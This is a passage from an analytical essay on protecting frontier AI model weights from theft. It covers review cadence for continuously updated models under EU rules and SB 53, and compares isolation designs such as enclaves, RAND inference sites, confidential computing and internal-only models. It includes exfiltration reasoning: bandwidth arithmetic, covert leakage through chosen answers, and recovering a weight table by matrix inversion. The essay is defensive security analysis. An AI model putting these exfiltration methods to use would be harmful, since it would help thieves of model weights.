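| EU guidelines, same provider | Never as a new model, but risk assessment is continuous |
| EU guidelines, updates by another company | At update 334 if the computing power adds up, otherwise possibly never |
| EU Code of Practice | Before every 100th update, and after six months at the latest |
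| SB 53 | Every 100th update or never, depending on the developer's definition |
| OpenAI's framework | About every 100th update if OpenAI compares with the last report, plus a decision every six months |

The first row applies Barez's standard for frozen models to this one. If a full review took a week, nearly eight reviews would be in progress at any time. If every update had to wait for its review before release, and training had to wait for users' reactions to that release, a cycle would take about eight days instead of 22 hours, and the company could release about 46 updates a year.

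In the row for another company, each update uses an assumed 0.1% of the original model's training compute. The total passes one third of that compute at update 334, in early November if the updates began in January. The European Commission refers to the computing power "used for the modification" and doesn't say in that part of the guidelines whether to add up the compute for a series of modifications.

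Under the Code, a company should consider the combined effect of its updates, because it has to check whether the justification in its last report still holds. A company that wrongly judged each update on its own would still face the six-month deadline. It might try to claim the exception for companies that will release a more capable model in less than a month, since each day's update is slightly better than the last. But the guidelines treat each update as the same model, and a model goes on the market only once, so the exception shouldn't apply. Neither document addresses this case directly.

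Under SB 53, how often the company must report depends on what "existing frontier model" means. The company never has to publish a new report if the term means yesterday's version, but has to publish about four a year if it means the version in the last report. The second reading fits the law's purpose much better, but SB 53 lets the company choose the method of comparison.

### An end, or only a date?

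When a developer releases an update as a dated snapshot, the reviewed release can mark the end of a protected stage. The developer freezes the checkpoint, reviews it and never trains that snapshot again. But the review has to happen inside the isolated site because a bad result may lead to more training, as with OpenAI's A/B test. Under the Code, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Outside evaluators would have to work at the site or send their questions across its boundary.

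In the example with 400 updates, about 99 of every 100 releases go out without a full review. The reviewed version is itself updated 22 hours later, so the review happens while training is still under way. The company could make each review the end of a training stage by pausing updates for it and serving only reviewed versions, but it would then be making quarterly refreshes.

Under the Code, a Model Report must describe how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, which implies that work on the model will continue.

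The duty to guard the weights also continues after a model passes a review. The AI Act calls for adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, where appropriate, throughout the model's lifecycle. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes strong protections that last until the developer publicly releases or decommissions the model. For a model with secret weights, public release presumably means publishing the weights, because they can still be stolen from a server that answers customers. On that reading, the protections for a model like Anthropic's Opus 4 last at least until the company retires it.

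## What could be isolated instead of a final stage?

A developer could isolate a set of machines or a single model instead of a training stage. For the models that most need protection, the strongest option is to isolate every system that holds their weights, use the models only in-house, and bring in outside data in batches. None of the designs below gives similar protection to a model that serves the general public.

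| What the developer isolates | What this protects | How often the model can change | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every system that holds the weights | All copies of the model | As often as the developer likes | Research under heavy restrictions, and few outside users | Training methods |
| A purpose-built inference site | The copy at that site | Every few months | New buildings and inflexible software | Copies at the training site and elsewhere |
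| Hardware that locks the weights | Weights on the chips that run them | Several times a day, in principle | Hardware that is partly still a proposal | The model's answers, and the list of approved software |
| Only the strongest model line | The internal model | As often as the developer likes | Lost sales | The public model, which may be nearly as good |
| A frozen copy, with updates in batches | That copy, between deliveries | Monthly or quarterly | Out-of-date models | The original, if its machines are less secure |

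### Every system that holds the weights

In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues draw the innermost boundary around Weight Enclaves, which contain both the machines that train the model and those that serve it. This boundary stays in place for as long as the model is worth stealing, so nobody has to decide when training ends. The developer can update the weights inside it every few minutes.

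The burden of isolation falls on the people who work with the model every day. One way to reduce it is to keep most of them outside the isolated environment and let them use the model without access to its files. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's security and safety targets, lists a trial of this among the projects the company was considering in February. All staff would have used an API, even for research and training, so a researcher could have started a training run and read the results without being able to copy the weights. Anthropic chose two other projects, so it is still unclear how much research people can do this way.

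For a public service, the difficulty is the volume of answers. Suppose a million people are receiving answers at once, at 50 tokens per second each. At four bytes per token, that is

1,000,000 × 50 × 4 = 200 MB per second.

A link that fast could transfer a 1 TB model out in 83 minutes, so a speed limit would hardly slow a thief. The developer could divide the work between many enclaves, each with a link so slow that stealing the model would take a year. But each link could serve only about 160 people, so the developer would need 6,250 enclaves, each with a full copy of the model and its own guards.

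The developer could also inspect what leaves the isolated system. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it has built a prototype of "inference verification", which runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights, mainly to detect tampering. A similar check at the boundary might also catch a thief who disguises pieces of the weights as answers, since the model would be unlikely to write such text. The thief could still leak a little data at a time by choosing among the many answers a model could plausibly give to most questions.

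Even a perfect boundary around the weights does not protect the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. In the earlier arithmetic, stolen methods lower *C*, the cost of turning a weaker model into the protected one.

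### Inference in purpose-built sites

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings used only to run trained models and protected well enough to withstand attacks by the most advanced states.

The design splits the site's computers into separate zones, so that someone who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. It also uses data diodes, which are links that physically work in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. Engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that the software passing messages between zones always follows its rules.

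In a basic arrangement of this kind, users' questions would enter through one diode and answers would leave through another. An attacker who took over the incoming side could send data in but would get nothing back. The outgoing diode still carries data out, so the proofs matter most there. If engineers can prove that the software on that side only sends text in a fixed format at a limited rate, an attacker would have to send the weights out in that format and at that rate.

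Training doesn't fit such a site. RAND intends it for already-trained models and lists fixed software among its constraints, but training changes the weights constantly, and engineers change the training code nearly as often. RAND's summary of the design doesn't cover how operators would load a new model, but an incoming diode could carry one in without letting data out.

A refresh every few months therefore looks feasible, at least when the new model runs on the old software. A successor with a different architecture might need new code and new proofs. The site would then be better suited to point releases than to new generations, the models a developer would most want to protect.

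RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. It thinks operators could build them today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5, but also much narrower, because the site does one job and hosts none of a laboratory's research. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that the site would withstand an attack by a state is still untested.

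Nevo suggested something similar in 2025. The US government would fund small pilot sites that run models but don't pretrain them. These would handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, take in models that turn out to be critical only after training. But if a model has already spent two months on ordinary servers, a thief may have it before the move, and the developer still has to find and delete every old copy. Nevo estimates that full-scale sites, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, would cost tens of billions of dollars.

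### Hardware that locks the weights

A much smaller boundary would go around the chip itself. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should work on first. A tamper-proof "secure weight module", hardware that guards weights against theft or misuse, ranked eighth for importance. Confidential computing, which secures weights in protected areas of a chip while they are in use, ranked fourth. Neither ranked in the top six for cost-effectiveness.

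Gekker and colleagues describe the module as something to design and build, so whether anyone can update the weights in it depends on a design that doesn't exist yet. Confidential computing is the nearest existing technology. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for serving models with it, and Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, presents it as a way to protect both the weights and users' data. The usual procedure is roughly this:

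1. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a separate key service.
2. When a serving machine starts, its chip produces a signed record of exactly which software it is running. This is called attestation.
3. The key service compares the record with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key to the protected area of the chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside that area. Even the machine's administrator sees only encrypted data.

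A model locked in this way is easy to replace. The developer encrypts the new weights, and the machines load them as they loaded the old ones. The serving software hasn't changed, so nobody has to approve it again. A developer could do this every five hours, or even send encrypted changes to the weights every few minutes. But a module with the weights built permanently into its circuits would need new hardware for every update.

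Training under confidential computing is harder, because every chip in the trainer would have to attest and thousands of them would have to exchange encrypted results at each step. Anthropic considered studying whether confidential computing could cover a model's whole development, but this was another project it didn't choose in April.

A lock also makes the list of approved software a valuable target, because anyone who can add a program to the list can add one that writes out the decrypted weights. Physical attacks remain possible too, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals a machine leaks, such as radio emissions.

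Some of the surrounding tools are at an early stage. The company OPAQUE has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. But its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### A strong model inside and a weaker one outside

A developer with two model lines can keep its strongest model on isolated machines for its own staff and sell access to a weaker one. It can update the public model as often as it likes, even in a live training loop with users, because the model that most needs protection stays isolated.

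The two lines can still exchange training data. The internal model can write training examples for the public one, which is a form of distillation. Ten billion tokens of examples would take up about 40 GB, which fits on one drive. Conversations from the public service can be sent to the internal line in batches, with the same risk of poisoning as any other outside text.

Keeping the strongest model in-house also prevents a kind of attack that securing the weights can't. Nevo lists model extraction and distillation among the ways to attack an AI system, and an attacker can attempt both by collecting a model's answers. Outsiders who can't query the internal model can copy only the public one this way.

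As with a previous release, isolation protects little if a thief can steal the public model and cheaply make it as good as the internal one. Distillation may make this easier, because a distilled public model already has some of the internal model's capabilities. The developer therefore has to keep a real advantage out of its public model while competitors sell their best models.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and decided not to release it to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that only a closed network of partners could use it, amid concerns about its cybersecurity capabilities. Those partners could still send it requests from outside the company, so it was probably not behind anything like an air gap. By November the restricted model was no longer separate from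 the public one, because Mythos 5.2 shared its weights with the public Fable 5.2.

The main cost of a separate internal line is lost sales, which matter less if the developer gains more from using the model internally than from selling it. Anthropic says in its roadmap that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI.

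A model that never goes on sale also gets less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports, including, at a minimum, every internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic discovers such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

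### Frozen copies and scheduled deliveries

A developer can also give an isolated site a frozen model and replace the model on fixed dates. The best public example of a frontier model on an isolated government network is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory announced in January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised o1 or another model from the same series, which researchers at three national laboratories would share. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved and was running o3.

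The laboratory also had to move the computer in the seven months between the announcements, so that gap doesn't measure how long a delivery takes. In its August announcement, the laboratory didn't describe how the weights reached the classified network or how anyone would replace them. OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks earlier, so o3 was no longer its newest model.

OpenAI's deployment of o3 at Los Alamos shows that a frontier developer will let its model run on a classified network that somebody else operates. It's weak evidence about protecting weights, because OpenAI was also serving o3 to ordinary customers, so a thief didn't need to break into Los Alamos to steal them. The classified network protected the laboratory's own work, such as its research on how plutonium ages.

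A fixed schedule leaves the isolated site with an older model. Suppose the developer improves its model steadily, delivers a new copy every *R* weeks, and needs *d* weeks to check and transport each one. The site's copy is then, on average,

*d* + *R*/2

weeks behind the developer's latest. With deliveries every 12 weeks and two weeks of preparation, the average delay is eight weeks, or about one release at the 2026 pace. Some faults needn't wait for the next delivery, because staff at the site can edit the system prompt.

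A schedule doesn't protect anything without a boundary, but it can make the other options easier to run. RAND's inference sites, for example, would suit a model that changes four times a year much better than one that changes every day.

### Could a developer protect only the base?

Even if most of a model's weights stay fixed and only small adapters change, a developer can't simply guard the base and leave the adapters outside, because every machine that runs or trains an adapter also needs the base.

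A more sophisticated version would keep the base in a secure module and let an ordinary chip handle the adapter. For each table of weights *W*, the chip would send the module an input *x*, get back *Wx*, and add the adapter's contribution. But anyone who controlled the chip would then see both the inputs and the module's replies. If each input contains *k* numbers, *k* independent inputs are enough to calculate the whole table:

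*W* = *YX*⁻¹,

where the columns of *X* are the inputs and the columns of *Y* are the replies. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 needs 4,096 inputs. The model produces one for every token it processes, so a text of about 3,000 words could be enough. Rounding errors would force the thief to collect more, but a busy server handles that much text very quickly. The adapter therefore has to run inside the protected hardware as well.

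A fixed base is more useful against tampering. The developer can check at any time that the base is still the approved file, and can remove an adapter that has learned something harmful.

### Is isolation feasible at all?

People who take the threat from states seriously disagree about which of these boundaries a frontier company could build. Some think nobody can secure a publicly served model against a capable state. Its weights sit in many data centres that need internet connections, and a company that withdrew them would lose nearly all its income. They think a company could secure an internal research model by running it on a limited number of protected servers.

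Others reply that even this isn't currently feasible, because building servers that could withstand attacks by a state would halt a company's frontier training for months, if not years. Some are more pessimistic still and argue that no one can reasonably expect to protect a file in constant use for two years, since states steal secrets from government networks too.

The pessimism about public models seems justified for now. The volume of answers makes it hard to limit what leaves the site, and RAND doesn't recommend its inference sites for general use. Installations like the one at Los Alamos don't change this, since guarding one copy well doesn't protect copies of the same weights elsewhere.

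Whether isolating an internal model would halt training depends on how the company does it. Training stops if the company has to convert the clusters it's already using. If it builds an isolated site alongside them, most work can continue until the move, but the company pays for extra buildings and chips. The SL5 Task Force hopes for something like this, with years of preparation followed by a switch within three to six months. If new models had to wait for the switch, the company would miss between one and four releases at the 2026 pace, which is a serious commercial loss but much smaller than the loss from years without training.

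When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it wrote that the safeguards it had once envisaged for its most capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cited RAND's 2024 judgement of SL5 as an illustration. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

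Version 3.4, from July, recommends that any developer whose models can automate AI research make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a top-tier state couldn't cause a catastrophe much more easily by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level below SL5. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to fund and complete ambitious security research projects.

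Anthropic does promise to delay its work if necessary in two situations. If it has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

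This position is mostly about competition and doesn't show that isolation would fail technically. Nevo similarly argued in 2025 that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone invests heavily in security, and concluded that the government should lead. The difficulty with Anthropic's approach is that if every company waits for the others, none will move first. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead partly addresses this, but may seldom apply while several companies release comparable models within weeks of each other.

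Anthropic has become more optimistic about the engineering, at least for inference. In May, after early discussions, it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments that imitate extreme security practices and was running workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had put less effort into the physical security these environments would need. It now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", but has announced no such plan for training. Its update doesn't include the productivity results, which would be the best available evidence on whether isolation would stop frontier work for months.
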